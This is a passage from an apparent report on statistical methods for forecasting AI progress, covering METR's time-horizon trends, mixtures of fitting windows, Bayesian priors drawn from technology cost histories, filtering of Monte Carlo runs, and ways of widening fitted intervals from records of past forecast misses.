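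According to Bot Mutiny's summary, *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), scores since October 2025 have grown 1.9 times as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other choices of analysis give ratios from 1.1 to 2.9. That range is about 1.5 times as wide as the interval on the log scale, so here too the analyst's choices matter more than the reported error.

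The estimate falls to 1.4 when METR includes models from all developers. METR suggests that Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or that its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than others. A third possible explanation is that developers sped up at different times. *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a thread begun in 2024, notes that progress at OpenAI roughly doubled in speed in mid-to-late 2024, when reasoning models arrived, while progress at Anthropic did so only in late 2025. If so, most of the baseline period would contain OpenAI's fast growth and Anthropic's slow growth, which would make the later acceleration look smaller for the industry than for Anthropic.

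The pseudonymous author nostalgebraist asks whether Anthropic just got the same boost from reinforcement learning a year later. METR instead guesses that AI assistance accounts for most of the current acceleration, though it thinks other factors probably contributed in late 2025. Outsiders can't settle the question from the published evidence because Anthropic redacted most of what METR found most informative.

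There is also a dispute over whether the data show faster growth or a single jump. A line fitted across a jump is steeper even if growth is the same before and after it. Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, considers it plausible that Anthropic's Mythos model brought future gains forward. Mythos costs about five times more, which suggests it is about five times larger, and Anthropic could not keep increasing model size at that pace.

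Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, accepts that a jump could fit the public models alone, but argues that the unreleased models rule it out. Recent additions, including internal models, raised the estimate from about 1.7 to 1.9. dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, redrew the chart and found that a jump at Mythos followed by a slope 1.63 times the earlier one also fits the data quite well. dprkay also suspects that two internal models are versions of public models with the same dates, in which case they add less independent evidence than two new models would.

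Sources disagree about the baseline for the 1.9 multiplier. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) describes it as the twelve months before October 2025, while Bot Mutiny and Mowshowitz give the longer period from March 2024. The difference affects forecasts because the multiplier should be applied to a growth rate from the same years as its baseline. Dividing METR's long-run doubling time of 196 days by 1.9 gives 103 days, but dividing the doubling time of 89 days since 2024 gives 47 days. Neither calculation is strictly valid, because the index and the time horizon measure different things.

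Cotra also gives a reason to doubt that the past year's pace is stable. Faster progress uses up the easier discoveries sooner, so AI's contribution to research would have to keep increasing to sustain the new pace without faster growth in computing power. Progress would accelerate again if that contribution increased faster than necessary, and slow down if it increased too slowly. We can't distinguish these cases by fitting a straight line to the year since October 2025.

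### A weighted mixture of windows

A forecaster doesn't have to pick one window. The simplest alternative is to treat the windows as competing hypotheses about the future, give each one a probability, and add their distributions in those proportions:

p(D) = w₁·p₁(D) + w₂·p₂(D).

Here D is the doubling time, p₁ and p₂ are the fitted distributions, and the weights w₁ and w₂ add up to one. In a Monte Carlo model, each run first picks a window at random according to the weights, then draws a doubling time from that window's distribution and keeps it for the whole run. A model that picked a new window every simulated year would mix fast and slow years within each run, which would make the forecast range for the three-year total far too narrow.

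Suppose METR's 2019 and 2023 fits each get a weight of one half, and both distributions are log-normal. The first has a median of 196.5 days and a log standard deviation of 0.08, borrowed from the older tasks. The second has a median of 130.8 days and a log standard deviation of 0.104. The variance of the mixture has two parts:

- The average variance within the two fits is 0.009.
- The variance between their centers is 0.041, which is the square of half the 0.41 gap.

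The total variance is 0.050, so the log standard deviation is 0.22, more than twice that of either fit. Over 80% of the variance comes from not knowing which window to use. The mixture has a median doubling time of 164 days, with a 95% interval of about 110 to 225 days. Over three years, doubling times in that interval produce growth of roughly 30 to 980 times.

This distribution has one peak near 131 days and another near 196. Only about 8% of its probability lies between 150 and 175 days, even though the median is in that range. Someone who thinks growth will probably settle between the two rates should also include intermediate start dates.

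Adding the 2024 fit, with weights of 25% on the 2019 fit, 50% on the 2023 fit and 25% on the 2024 fit, brings the median back to about 131 days and raises the log standard deviation to 0.30. METR gives no interval for the 2024 fit, so this calculation assumes it has the same spread as the 2023 fit.

The weights are still judgments, but readers can see them and substitute their own. Each weight should reflect how likely that window's growth rate is to continue, and the number of data points is a poor guide to that. Every model released after 2023 appears in both of the first two fits. A mixture can handle this overlap because it treats the fits as alternatives. Multiplying them together as if they were independent measurements would count the recent models twice.

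For hardware prices, by contrast, the recent trend was the slower one. Performance per dollar doubled every 1.5 years on the trend since 1940, but every 3.5 years on the trend from 2008 to 2018. Over ten years, the longer trend implies a 102-fold gain and the recent one a 7-fold gain.

Cotra's compromise of 2.5 years is equivalent to averaging the two growth rates with 70% of the weight on the recent decade. A mixture with the same weights would instead give a 70% chance of a 7-fold gain and a 30% chance of a 102-fold gain, ignoring the error within each fit. The average gain would be 36-fold, compared with 16-fold at Cotra's rate. A single compromise rate leaves out the possibility that either historical trend continues.

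### Reducing the weight on older data

A fitting window gives full weight to every observation after its start date and none to earlier ones. A smoother method reduces the weight with age. If h is the half-life of the weights, an observation that is a years old gets a weight of

w = 2^(−a/h).

The analyst then chooses the line that minimizes the weighted sum of squared gaps. With a half-life of one year, for example, an observation from three years ago counts one-eighth as much as a new one.

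An invented series of nine yearly observations illustrates this. The quantity doubled once a year for six years, then twice a year for two. The effective number of observations is the square of the sum of the weights, divided by the sum of their squares.

| Half-life of the weights | Estimated doublings per year | Effective observations |
|---|---|---|
| No reduction | 1.18 | 9.0 |
| 2 years | 1.33 | 5.3 |
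| 1 year | 1.53 | 3.0 |
| 6 months | 1.84 | 1.7 |

The current rate in this series is exactly two doublings a year. Only the shortest half-life gives an estimate close to that, and it relies on fewer than two effective observations. With noisy real data, an estimate based on so few observations could be badly wrong. The estimate no longer jumps when one old model drops out of the window, but the forecaster still has to choose the half-life. An honest analysis would show the results for several half-lives.

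Reducing the weight on older data works best when the growth rate drifts gradually. If reasoning models caused a sudden change in 2024, this method mixes data from before and after the change for years, whereas a new window starting at the change can separate the two periods at once.

### Weighting windows by past forecasts

The third approach tests how well each window would have predicted later data. The analyst goes back to an earlier date, fits every window using only the data available then, and forecasts the next measurement. The analyst then multiplies each window's weight by the probability density its forecast gave to the actual result, and rescales the weights to sum to one. Repeating this at successive dates gives more weight to windows that forecast well.

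METR's figures allow a rough test of these choices with one forecast. Starting from Claude Opus 4.5's time horizon of 5.3 hours in late 2025, the fits to data from 2019, 2023 and 2024 onward predict horizons of 19, 37 and 93 hours a year later. In November 2026, Faisal reported that recent models could finish tasks that take a person about a work week, or 40 hours.

The forecasts also need an allowance for error. METR's interval for Opus 4.5 runs from 170 to 729 minutes, a log standard deviation of 0.37, and the later measurement is probably at least as uncertain, so a combined log standard deviation of 0.5 is reasonable. If the three fits start with equal weights, the 2019 fit ends up with 22% of the weight, the 2023 fit with 63% and the 2024 fit with 15%.

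These weights are sensitive to the measured horizon. If the true horizon had been 60 hours, the 2024 fit would have received about 49% of the weight and the 2019 fit only 6%. METR also changed its tasks between the two measurements, and "about a work week" is imprecise. One year of data shifts the weights but does not rule out any of the windows.

More forecasts would help only if they came from periods with different kinds of change. Short windows do well in the year after an acceleration and badly in the first year of a slowdown. The time-horizon series has an acceleration and no clear slowdown, so short windows will tend to score better on it, an advantage they may lose if progress slows.

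Scoring models on how well they fit past data is even less informative. *(Updated) METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* fitted several growth curves to METR's results and found that they agreed closely about the past but disagreed strongly about the future. Its main score measures how well a model predicts observations left out of the fit, and the curves' scores differed by at most about six points. The post concludes that the data cannot distinguish between the curves. But the score is a sum of logarithms, so a formula that weights curves by exponentiating their scores would give the best curve about 400 times the weight of the worst. Automatic weighting could therefore produce near-certainty about the future from a small difference in how well the curves describe the past.

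## Bayesian priors on growth rates and how data update them

A Bayesian prior adds information from outside the data series, whereas a fitting window only selects data within it. Bayes' rule combines the prior with the fitted estimate.

### The update with normal distributions

The calculation is short when the prior and the fitted estimate are both normal on the log scale. Let the prior have center m₀ and standard deviation s₀, and let the fit have center m₁ and standard error s₁, all in natural-log units. Precision is one divided by the variance. The result, called the posterior, is also normal, with

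precision = 1/s₀² + 1/s₁²

center = (m₀/s₀² + m₁/s₁²) ÷ (1/s₀² + 1/s₁²).

The precisions add, and the new center is the precision-weighted average of the other two.

In the running example, suppose a forecaster had expected the compute needed for a given language-model performance to halve every 16 months, with a log standard deviation of 0.4. That prior puts 95% of its probability between 7.3 and 35 months. The fitted estimate is 8.4 months, with a log standard deviation of 0.295.

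| | Halving time | Log standard deviation | Precision | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prior | 16 months | 0.40 | 6.25 | 35% |
| Fit | 8.4 months | 0.295 | 11.5 | 65% |
| Posterior | 10.5 months | 0.237 | 17.7 | |

The posterior's 95% interval for the halving time is 6.6 to 16.8 months. A halving time of 10.5 months cuts the compute requirement by a factor of about 50 over five years, compared with 140 for the fit alone and 13 for the prior alone.

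Adding the prior to the fit raises the estimated chance of a serious slowdown surprisingly little. The probability that the halving time exceeds two years is 16% under the prior alone, 1 in 5,000 under the fit alone, and about 1 in 4,000 under the posterior. The prior shifts the center of the distribution toward slower progress but also narrows the distribution, because the formula treats the prior and the fit as independent measurements of the same constant.

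The result also depends on the error of the fit. When Ho and colleagues allowed for uncertainty about the form of their equation, they estimated a halving time of 7.8 months with a log standard deviation of about 0.63. The same prior then gets 71% of the weight, and the posterior is centered at 13 months, with a 95% interval of 6.7 to 25 months. A forecaster who understates the error of the fit therefore gives the prior too little weight.

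### Growth rates of other technologies

One way to choose a prior is to look at how fast other technologies have improved. Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, collected yearly cost data for 66 technologies, from transistors to beer, and found statistically significant improvement in 53 of them. For those 53, their estimates imply a typical halving time for costs of about ten years, with a log standard deviation of about 0.9 between technologies.

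In the running example, this prior gets only 10% of the weight, but its rates are so much slower than the fitted rate that it still moves the central estimate to 11 months. It is also a poor match for AI, because a halving time of 8.4 months is a decline of 0.99 log units per year, faster than any technology in the collection. DNA sequencing comes closest, at 0.84.

Computing hardware and genomics are a more natural comparison for AI. Their five series (transistors, memory chips, hard disks, laser diodes and DNA sequencing) have a geometric mean halving time of 16 months, with a log standard deviation of 0.32. Allowing for the small number of examples, that is close to the illustrative prior. But the forecaster has to decide which technologies resemble AI, and that decision moves the prior's median from ten years to 16 months.

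Both versions leave out technologies that failed to improve. Farmer and Lafond dropped 13 for lack of significant progress, including nuclear electricity, whose cost rose. A prior on the logarithm of the halving time can't represent such cases, because a technology that has stopped improving has no halving time. A forecaster who takes stagnation seriously can instead put the prior on the growth rate itself, or give stagnation a separate probability. The full set of 66 is not a random sample either, since the main criterion for including a technology was data availability.

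### How the technology forecasts performed

Farmer and Lafond tested their method by hindcasting, or forecasting from past dates. From each possible date, they averaged the previous five annual changes in log cost and projected that average up to 20 years ahead. This gave them 6,391 forecasts to compare with actual costs.

Their model is a random walk with drift. Each year's cost changes by a constant amount plus a random shock, and the shocks accumulate instead of fading back toward a fixed line. If K is the typical size of a shock, H the number of years ahead and m the number of past changes in the average, the expected squared error is roughly

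K² × (H + H²/m).

The H inside the brackets comes from future shocks, and H²/m comes from error in the estimated growth rate. With so few past changes, estimating K as well makes the errors somewhat larger.

The actual errors grew with the forecast horizon much as the formula predicts, but the squared errors were about twice as large as predicted. Farmer and Lafond could match them by assuming that 63% of each shock carries over into the next year's change. Direct estimates from the individual series averaged only about 25%, so Farmer and Lafond acknowledge that the model may be wrong in some respects. In forecasts more than 11 years ahead, progress tended to be slightly slower than predicted, though few series are long enough to test this.

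Longer histories gave better forecasts, at least up to 16 yearly changes. Farmer and Lafond also tried histories of up to 35 changes, with similar results, though only five technologies had enough data for the longest. This supports using long fitting windows for ordinary technologies, where growth rates seem fairly stable. The hindcasts also include occasional abrupt changes in trend, which a regression's standard error does not account for.

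*How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (Lafond, Bailey and colleagues, 2017) reports a similar test on 51 technologies. In an experience curve, cost depends on cumulative production instead of time, and falls by a fixed percentage each time cumulative production doubles. The experience curves did only slightly better than a plain time trend, even though the test used the true future production figures, which a real forecaster wouldn't have.

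An experience curve, which predicts cost from cumulative production, usually gives almost the same forecast as a time trend because cumulative production tends to grow smoothly and exponentially. For solar panels, log cost fell by 0.38 for each unit rise in log cumulative production, which grew by 0.318 a year. Multiplying these gives a yearly decline of 0.121 in log cost, the same as the direct time trend. The two forecasts differ only when production growth speeds up or slows down. An experience-curve prior would therefore be most useful to a forecaster who expects AI investment to depart from its trend, but it also requires a forecast of that investment.

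Neither paper tests a prior of the kind described here. Farmer and Lafond estimate each technology's growth rate from its own history, and use data from other technologies only to set the carry-over percentage. Their results support extrapolation with realistic error bars, but don't show that pulling a fast-growing technology's estimated rate toward the average would have improved its forecast.

### Hierarchical models

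A hierarchical model estimates the prior and the individual growth rates together. It assumes that each technology has its own true rate, drawn from a common distribution whose center and spread are also unknown. If T is the spread of true rates and s is the standard error for one technology, the weight on that technology's own data is

T² / (T² + s²).

Short, noisy series move a long way toward the group average, and long, steady ones barely move.

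In a rough calculation with the five hardware and genomics series, the estimated rates have a spread of 0.18 log units per year. Sampling noise explains part of this, leaving a spread in the true rates, T, of about 0.135. DNA sequencing has only 13 years of data and very large shocks, so the standard error of its rate is 0.24. The model therefore gives the sequencing data a weight of about 24% and lowers the estimated rate from 0.84 to about 0.6. The transistor series is much steadier, and its rate stays at 0.50.

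With this method, the forecaster doesn't have to choose the prior's spread by hand, but still has to choose the group of technologies. Five technologies also provide little information about T, so a careful analysis would include that uncertainty in the forecast.

### Priors from stated forecasts

Forecasters can also state a prior directly, usually as percentiles. In January 2026, Cotra forecast the longest 50% time horizon that METR would have measured by the end of the year. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives her median as 24 hours and her 20th and 80th percentiles as about 15 and 40 hours. The trend from 2019 to 2025 implied a little under 20 hours, and she raised that estimate because recent growth might be faster. The 20th and 80th percentiles of a normal distribution are 1.68 standard deviations apart, so a lognormal prior with her percentiles has a log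 standard deviation of ln(40/15)/1.68, or 0.58.

By early March, METR had measured Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon at about 12 hours, while Cotra's median implied roughly seven hours for a model released at that time. But the 95% interval ran from 5.3 to 66 hours, a log standard deviation of 0.64. A measurement this noisy, taken only two and a half months after the previous one, is weak evidence about the growth rate. Assuming steady growth, a formal update raises Cotra's median for December from 24 hours to about 26.

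Cotra reacted more strongly and called her January forecasts "much too conservative". The tasks of about 40 hours that Faisal reported in November are at her original 80th percentile. Her reaction therefore came closer to the outcome than the formula did, though one case isn't enough to tell which approach is generally better.

Researchers can also ask forecasters in advance how new data would change their estimates. METR (2025) asked experts and superforecasters for the probability of a three-fold acceleration in AI progress, and how certain evaluation results would change that probability. If AI did better than human researchers on month-long open-ended projects, the median estimates would rise to 20.5% for experts and 18% for superforecasters. Scores above human level on RE-Bench, a set of day-long research tasks, would change their estimates little, because many already expected AI to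 reach the top of that benchmark by 2027.

Stated priors can be badly biased. Farmer and Lafond note that experts may share the same information, follow one another or have a vested interest in the answer. They cite forecasts of US nuclear power costs, which were too low by a factor of about three for several decades.

### The strength of a prior

A log standard deviation of 0.4 gives most people little sense of how strongly a prior will resist new data. Converting it into an equivalent number of observations helps. In the running example, the prior has 54% of the precision of a fit to about 231 language models, so it would be equivalent to about 126 models if every model contributed equally. That is a lot for a prior that allows anything from seven months to nearly three years. The number is only a guide, because models are not equally informative and many share innovations.

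For yearly data that follow a random walk, the prior is worth

K² / s²

years, where s is its standard deviation for the growth rate. A halving time of 16 months is a growth rate of 0.52, and a log standard deviation of 0.4 makes s about 0.21. Farmer and Lafond found that faster technologies have larger shocks, with K roughly equal to 0.02 plus 0.76 times the growth rate, which gives 0.42 here. The prior is therefore worth four years of data. If shocks carry over from year to year as strongly as in their hindcasts, each year of data is worth about half as much and the prior counts for nearly eight.

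For a ten-year forecast based on five past changes, the error formula gives a variance of 30 K², of which 20 K² comes from error in the estimated growth rate. Four extra years of information would reduce that part to 11 K² and the total to 21 K². The remaining 10 K² comes from future shocks, which no prior can reduce.

Working backward from a revised forecast also shows how much weight the forecaster gave the data. In the AI Futures Project's April revision, for example, Kokotajlo moved from 5.5 months to 4, and Lifland moved to 4.5. If we treat METR's 2.9-month fit to data since 2024 as the new evidence, this implies that Kokotajlo gave it half the weight and Lifland just under a third. Neither presented the change as a Bayesian calculation, and Kokotajlo and colleagues also cite other reasons for it. But if METR's fit had a log standard deviation near 0.1, weights this low would require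 very firm prior beliefs or a view that the true error was much larger.

### When the prior and the data disagree

Before combining a prior with a fit, the forecaster should check whether they are compatible. The distance between their centers, divided by √(s₀² + s₁²), measures their disagreement in standard deviations. It is 1.3 in the running example, and a gap at least that large would occur about 19% of the time if both distributions were right.

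Suppose instead that the prior is centered on 16 months and the estimate on four, each with a log standard deviation of 0.2. The gap is now 4.9 standard deviations. With normal distributions, the posterior is centered on eight months, with a 95% interval of 6.1 to 10.6. The prior's 95% interval was 10.8 to 23.7 months and the estimate's was 2.7 to 5.9, so the posterior's narrow interval lies entirely between them, in a range that was improbable under both.

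This happens because normal distributions have thin tails. A heavy-tailed distribution, such as Student's t with few degrees of freedom, gives more probability to large errors. If only one source has heavy tails and the two conflict severely, the posterior falls close to the other source. If the prior in this example is a t distribution with three degrees of freedom and a scale of 0.2, the posterior center is 4.5 months, with an interval of roughly 3.0 to 6.8. If the estimate has the heavy tails instead, the center is about 14 months. If both have heavy tails, the posterior has one peak near each source.

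The forecaster therefore has to decide in advance which source is more likely to be badly wrong. A large and careful dataset should probably count for more than a general belief about technology. But if the surprising estimate comes from a handful of models on a new benchmark, the benchmark is more likely to be wrong than the prior.

The shape of the prior affects how unusual AI looks against the full technology collection. If one bell curve describes all 53 improvement rates, the 8.4-month language-model fit is 2.9 standard deviations from the mean, a gap that should occur less than once in 250 tries. But the rates look more like two groups, 48 slow and five fast. A prior with two bell curves, weighted by group size, gives AI a 9% probability of belonging to the fast group, and the language-model fit raises that to over 99%. The posterior center is again about 11 months, but the forecaster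 no longer has to treat AI as an extreme exception.

### Updating by filtering simulations

A large forecasting model rarely has a formula for its posterior, because its inputs interact and new evidence often concerns something the model calculates rather than one of the inputs. Forecasters can instead update the model by filtering. They run the Monte Carlo model as usual and keep only the runs whose simulated history matches the new observation. The remaining runs give the updated distributions for both the inputs and the forecast dates.

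Keeping only the simulation runs that match an observation applies Bayes' rule with a likelihood of one for runs that match and zero for the rest. This automatically preserves combinations of inputs that together fit the observation. If either fast algorithmic progress or strong automation could explain it, the remaining runs will include some with each. But rare observations leave few runs. If one run in 100 matches, 10,000 simulations leave only 100 for estimating the new median.

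The AI Futures Project used this method in November 2026, after METR reported that Anthropic's progress had roughly doubled in speed. Lifland and colleagues inferred that AI itself was making progress 1.7 times as fast as the historical rate. Less than three months earlier, Kokotajlo's model-based distribution, the group's most aggressive, had assigned less than a 4% chance to an acceleration at least that large by November.

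They then kept the model and its input distributions but selected only the simulated paths with an acceleration of 1.7 in November 2026. In those paths, the median date for a superhuman AI researcher was February 2027. They define this milestone as roughly the point where a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI. In August, Kokotajlo had forecast a 50% chance of reaching it before 2029.

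Adding a second condition, an acceleration of 1.2 in May 2026, moved the forecast date later. Most paths that reach 1.7 by November accelerate very sharply and keep accelerating afterward. A path already at 1.2 in May climbs more gradually. One observation fixes the level of the acceleration but not how fast it is rising, and the forecast depends heavily on both.

The group also used several simpler methods.

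| Method | Superhuman AI researcher |
|---|---|
| Model filtered on 1.7 in November 2026 | February 2027 |
| Extrapolating AI's research judgment | July or September 2027 |
| Extrapolating research speedup per point of capability | July or December 2027 |
| Extrapolating automation levels at Anthropic | late 2027 |
| Extrapolating staff's reported speedup | mid-2028 |

The filtered model predicts the earliest date, partly because it includes further automation. It also usually assumes that AI was already better at research judgment (choosing what to try next) than the simple extrapolation assumes. In the median surviving path, AI matched the median human researcher on this skill by September 2026, which people inside the companies could check.

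### What the filtered forecast can establish

Filtering shows what the model implies if the observation is correct and the model's structure is sound. It can't test either condition.

A filter that accepts only runs at 1.7 treats that number as exact. METR says that much of the evidence Anthropic redacted had several plausible interpretations, and that it would not have been surprised by an overall acceleration anywhere from 1.3 to 3. Suppose the August distribution had a median of 1.25 (invented for this example) and a 4% chance of exceeding 1.7, and the new figure has a log standard deviation of 0.2. With normal distributions, the update would put the acceleration at about 1.4. More generally, weighting each run by how well it fits an uncertain measurement would produce a smaller change than requiring an exact match.

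How much of the acceleration is due to AI is also disputed. Tadepalli (2026), in *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, argues that METR ruled out faster growth in the computation used to train models, but not in the computation used for research experiments. In a model by the researcher Ryan Greenblatt, doubling experimental computation relative to its trend would speed up progress by a factor of 1.24, even if AI's contribution did not change. Tadepalli thinks Anthropic probably did expand its experimental computation, since more productive researchers can use more experiments.

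Other evidence offers a check on the 1.7 figure. Cotra reasons that researchers' labor is only one input to better algorithms, and algorithms are only one input to better AI. For AI to double the overall pace of progress, algorithmic progress must therefore speed up by a factor of perhaps 2 to 3. If labor and experimental computation matter equally, labor must speed up by the square of that, or 4 to 9. She raises this to about 10 because ideas get harder to find. Anthropic's staff reported about 12 in informal polls.

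Tadepalli finds such numbers implausible. He calculates that even a sevenfold speedup would mean Anthropic would rather lose 98% of its researchers than its frontier AI. OpenAI asked its staff a similar question, and the median researcher would give up 40% of headcount, or 30% of the team's computation, to keep using frontier AI instead of GPT-5.2. Tadepalli converts this into a labor speedup of about 1.3 and an overall acceleration of 1.10 to 1.12. The survey covers a different company and compares new models with an older one, not with having no AI, so it probably gives too low a figure for Anthropic. But filtering on 1.1 would select very different paths from filtering on 1.7.

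Even if 1.7 is right, the surprise is evidence against the model. Suppose a forecaster was 90% confident in the model's structure, and thought an acceleration this large had a 4% chance if the structure was right and a 20% chance if it was wrong. After the observation, confidence in the structure falls to 64%. Filtering leaves out this update because every surviving run comes from the same model. Lifland and colleagues looked for reasons their model had been wrong, in both its inputs and its structure, but reached no firm conclusion.

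The surviving runs also come from the far tail of the August distribution. Forecasters choose the middle of an input distribution with some care, but its tails often follow from a convenient formula. After a surprise of this size, that formula strongly influences the forecast. A different tail could have given August's 1.7 the same 4% probability through a different mixture of causes, and so led to a different date for the superhuman researcher.

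A filter can also update forecasts on questions that the observation doesn't address. In November, the group gave a 35% to 65% chance that AI would outperform top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. Tadepalli objects that METR's report concerns the automation of AI research and contains no evidence on whether AI researchers could then quickly master other fields, where data may be slow to collect. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, adds that much of the evidence comes from tasks with clear answers. The model assumes a link between research automation and broader abilities, so selecting paths with faster research automation also brings forward the forecast dates for those abilities.

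## Widening a fitted interval by judgment

Combining a prior with a fit usually makes a forecast look more precise. But a forecaster who distrusts the fit often wants a wider interval with the same center. The simplest way to widen it is to multiply the spread by a widening factor, a number the forecaster chooses by judgment.

The multiplication should happen on the log scale. If the fit has median M and log standard deviation s, and the widening factor is k, the new 95% interval runs from

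M × e^(−1.96ks) to M × e^(1.96ks).

For Ho and colleagues' halving time of 8.4 months, a factor of 1.5 raises the log standard deviation from 0.295 to 0.44. The 95% interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months becomes about 3.5 to 20 months. Stretching the interval in months instead would be a mistake, because a factor of 2.2 would push its lower end below zero.

Widening the interval matters most in the tails. For example, it raises the probability of a halving time above two years from about 1 in 5,000 to about 1 in 110.

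For this fit, multiplying the statistical error by 1.5 has the same effect as adding an independent error with a log standard deviation of 0.33. The two methods would give different results with more data. If a larger dataset cut the statistical error to 0.1, the factor would give a total of 0.15, while the added error would give 0.34. An added error better describes most doubts about AI trends because more data would not resolve them. For example, a biased benchmark stays biased however many models researchers test on it. A forecaster who prefers a factor should reconsider its size whenever the dataset grows.

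Some of the missing error can also be measured. When Ho and colleagues allowed for the choice of equation, their log standard deviation rose to 0.63, so a factor of 1.5 doesn't cover even the uncertainty they found.

### Using the record of past misses

One way to choose the factor is to check how often similar intervals have missed the true value. Shlyakhter (1994), in *An Improved Framework for Uncertainty Analysis*, did this for physical measurements. He paired an early measurement of each quantity with a much more precise later one, treated the later value as the truth, and divided the difference between the two by the early measurement's standard error. The electron mass that physicists recommended in 1961, for example, was 3.3 standard errors from the value they accepted in 1990.

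Shlyakhter analyzed 340 such pairs from particle and nuclear physics. If the errors had been normal and of the stated size, about 5% of the gaps would have exceeded two standard errors, but between 15% and 30% did. About 5% exceeded four standard errors, roughly 700 times the share expected under a normal distribution.

To explain this, Shlyakhter supposed that the stated standard errors are too small by varying amounts. In his model, the true standard deviation is t times the stated one, where t is at least one and its excess over one follows half of a bell curve with spread u. Averaging over all values of t gives a distribution with roughly exponential tails, which are longer when u is larger. The physical measurements fit a u of about 1. At that value, a 95% interval must extend 3.8 stated standard errors either way instead of 1.96, a widening factor of 1.9.

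No single factor reproduces this distribution exactly, because the tails stretch more than the middle. By the same formula, the factor is about 1.7 for a 68% interval and 2.2 for a 99% interval. Shlyakhter also tried a normal distribution with an inflated standard deviation, but ruled it out because it fitted the physics data so poorly.

Forecasts did much worse than measurements. Shlyakhter (1994), in *Uncertainty Estimates in Scientific Models*, examined the US Energy Department's projections for 1990, made in 1983, 1985 and 1987. Each set gave low, reference and high values for about 180 sectors of the energy economy. He assumed that the range from low to high was meant to have a 68% chance of containing the outcome, which makes half the range one standard deviation. The errors fitted a u of 3.4, and those in United Nations population projections fitted a u of about 3. When u is 3, a 95%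 interval has to extend about eight standard deviations either way, 4.1 times as far as under a normal distribution.

Even that is generous to the energy forecasters, because Shlyakhter left out about a quarter of the sectors, where the misses were too large to blame on the values fed into the model. The projections made in 1987 had somewhat smaller errors than those made in 1983, but their ranges were also narrower, so large misses relative to the range were about as common. In *Quantifying the credibility of energy projections from trends in past data*, Shlyakhter, Kammen and colleagues (1994) add that triangular distributions, which modelers often draw between a low and a high value, perform worse than normal ones because they give outliers no probability.

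None of these records concerns AI. Farmer and Lafond's hindcasts of technology costs are a closer match. Their squared errors were about twice the predicted size, which implies widening an interval by a factor of 1.4. AI's own record is short and less reassuring. On its older tasks, METR's interval for the doubling time since 2019 was 162 to 223 days. It would have needed widening by a factor of about 3.4 to reach the 110 days reported in November 2026. The interval describes past growth, and one miss isn't enough to set a factor, but anyone who used the interval as a forecast was badly overconfident.

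### Using disagreement between estimates

When several estimates of the same quantity exist, their disagreement can set the factor. The physicists who compile the Particle Data Group's *Review of Particle Physics* (2024), a standard reference on particle properties, average measurements in proportion to their precision. They then calculate a scale factor,

S = √(χ² / (N − 1)),

where N is the number of measurements. To get χ², they divide each measurement's distance from the average by its stated error, square the results and add them up. If the stated errors are right, χ² should be close to N − 1 and S close to one. A larger S suggests that at least one team underestimated its error. Since the compilers don't know which, they assume that every team did so by the same factor, and multiply the error of the average by S.

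They never use S to shrink an error, even when the measurements agree better than expected. If the measurements disagree very strongly, they may publish no average, or replace the calculated error with an educated guess. Scaling does not change the central value, and readers can recover the original error by dividing the scaled one by S.

Ho and colleagues' three straight-line estimates are 14.9, 5.9 and 6.9 months. If each has a log standard deviation of 0.295, their average on the log scale is 8.5 months and χ² is 5.7. The expected χ² is 2, so S is √(5.7/2), or about 1.7. Multiplying the standard error by S widens the 95% interval for the average from 6.1–11.8 months to 4.8–14.8 months.

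Three numbers determine S only roughly, and these three come from one dataset. Estimates that share an error will agree with each other and give a small S, however wrong they are. The Particle Data Group acknowledges a related problem, citing work by the physicist B. N. Taylor showing that the main cluster of measurements is wrong fairly often while the outlier is right. Taylor concluded that the choice of data matters more than the averaging procedure. *Alternative to the application of PDG scale factors* (Erler and Ferro-Hernandez, 2020) presents a more general statistical method that allows for unknown systematic effects in the measurements and in the theory used to interpret them.

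### Lowering the stated probability

A forecaster can also keep the interval but assign it a lower probability. Collins, Knutti and colleagues (2013) did this in *Long-term Climate Change*, part of the 2013 report by the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate research. They took the 5–95% range of a large set of climate models, which would normally imply a 90% probability, and called it "likely", which in IPCC usage means a probability of at least 66%. On the highest emissions path, for example, that range was 2.6 to 4.8 °C of warming between 1986–2005 and 2081–2100.

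Collins and colleagues based the discount on the IPCC's separate assessment of the transient climate response, the warming reached by the time carbon dioxide has gradually doubled. The IPCC's "likely" range for that quantity coincided with the models' 5–95% range, so Collins and colleagues also applied the label "likely" to the models' temperature projections.

For a normal distribution, a 90% range extends 1.645 standard deviations either way and a 66% range extends 0.954. Relabelling a 90% range as a 66% range therefore implies that the new 90% range should be 1.7 times as wide, or less if the original range's true probability is above 66%. With the full factor, the 90% range for the highest emissions path would be about 1.8 to 5.6 °C. Collins and colleagues applied a similar discount to thresholds. On a moderate emissions path, 79% of the models exceeded 2 °C of warming since 1850–1900,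 but Collins and colleagues rated that outcome only "more likely than not" (above 50%).

Relabelling has the advantage of not specifying the tails, but a Monte Carlo model requires a complete distribution, so a forecaster who relabels an input still has to choose the tails.

The next table applies these factors to the 8.4-month halving time. The two rows based on Shlyakhter use his distribution with exponential tails, and the others use a log-normal.

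| Basis for the factor | Factor at 95% | 95% interval, months | Chance of more than two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fit alone | 1 | 4.7 to 15 | 0.02% |
| Technology hindcasts | 1.4 | 3.7 to 19 | 0.6% |
| IPCC relabelling | 1.7 | 3.1 to 23 | 2% |
| Physical measurements | 1.9 | 2.7 to 26 | 3% |
| Energy and population projections | 4.1 | 0.8 to 92 | 13% |

The factors in the first four rows are useful to a forecaster. The last factor would imply that the fit contains almost no information, which seems too pessimistic for a regression on about 231 models. It comes from scenario ranges to which Shlyakhter, not the forecasters, attached a probability. A factor between 1.5 and 2 looks defensible for a fitted AI trend, in addition to any error that the analyst can measure directly.

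### Adjusted forecasts of the Automated Coder

The AI Futures Project's forecasters adjust their model's output, the date of the Automated Coder, to allow for what the model leaves out. They set the size of the adjustment largely by intuition. The result is their all-things-considered forecast.

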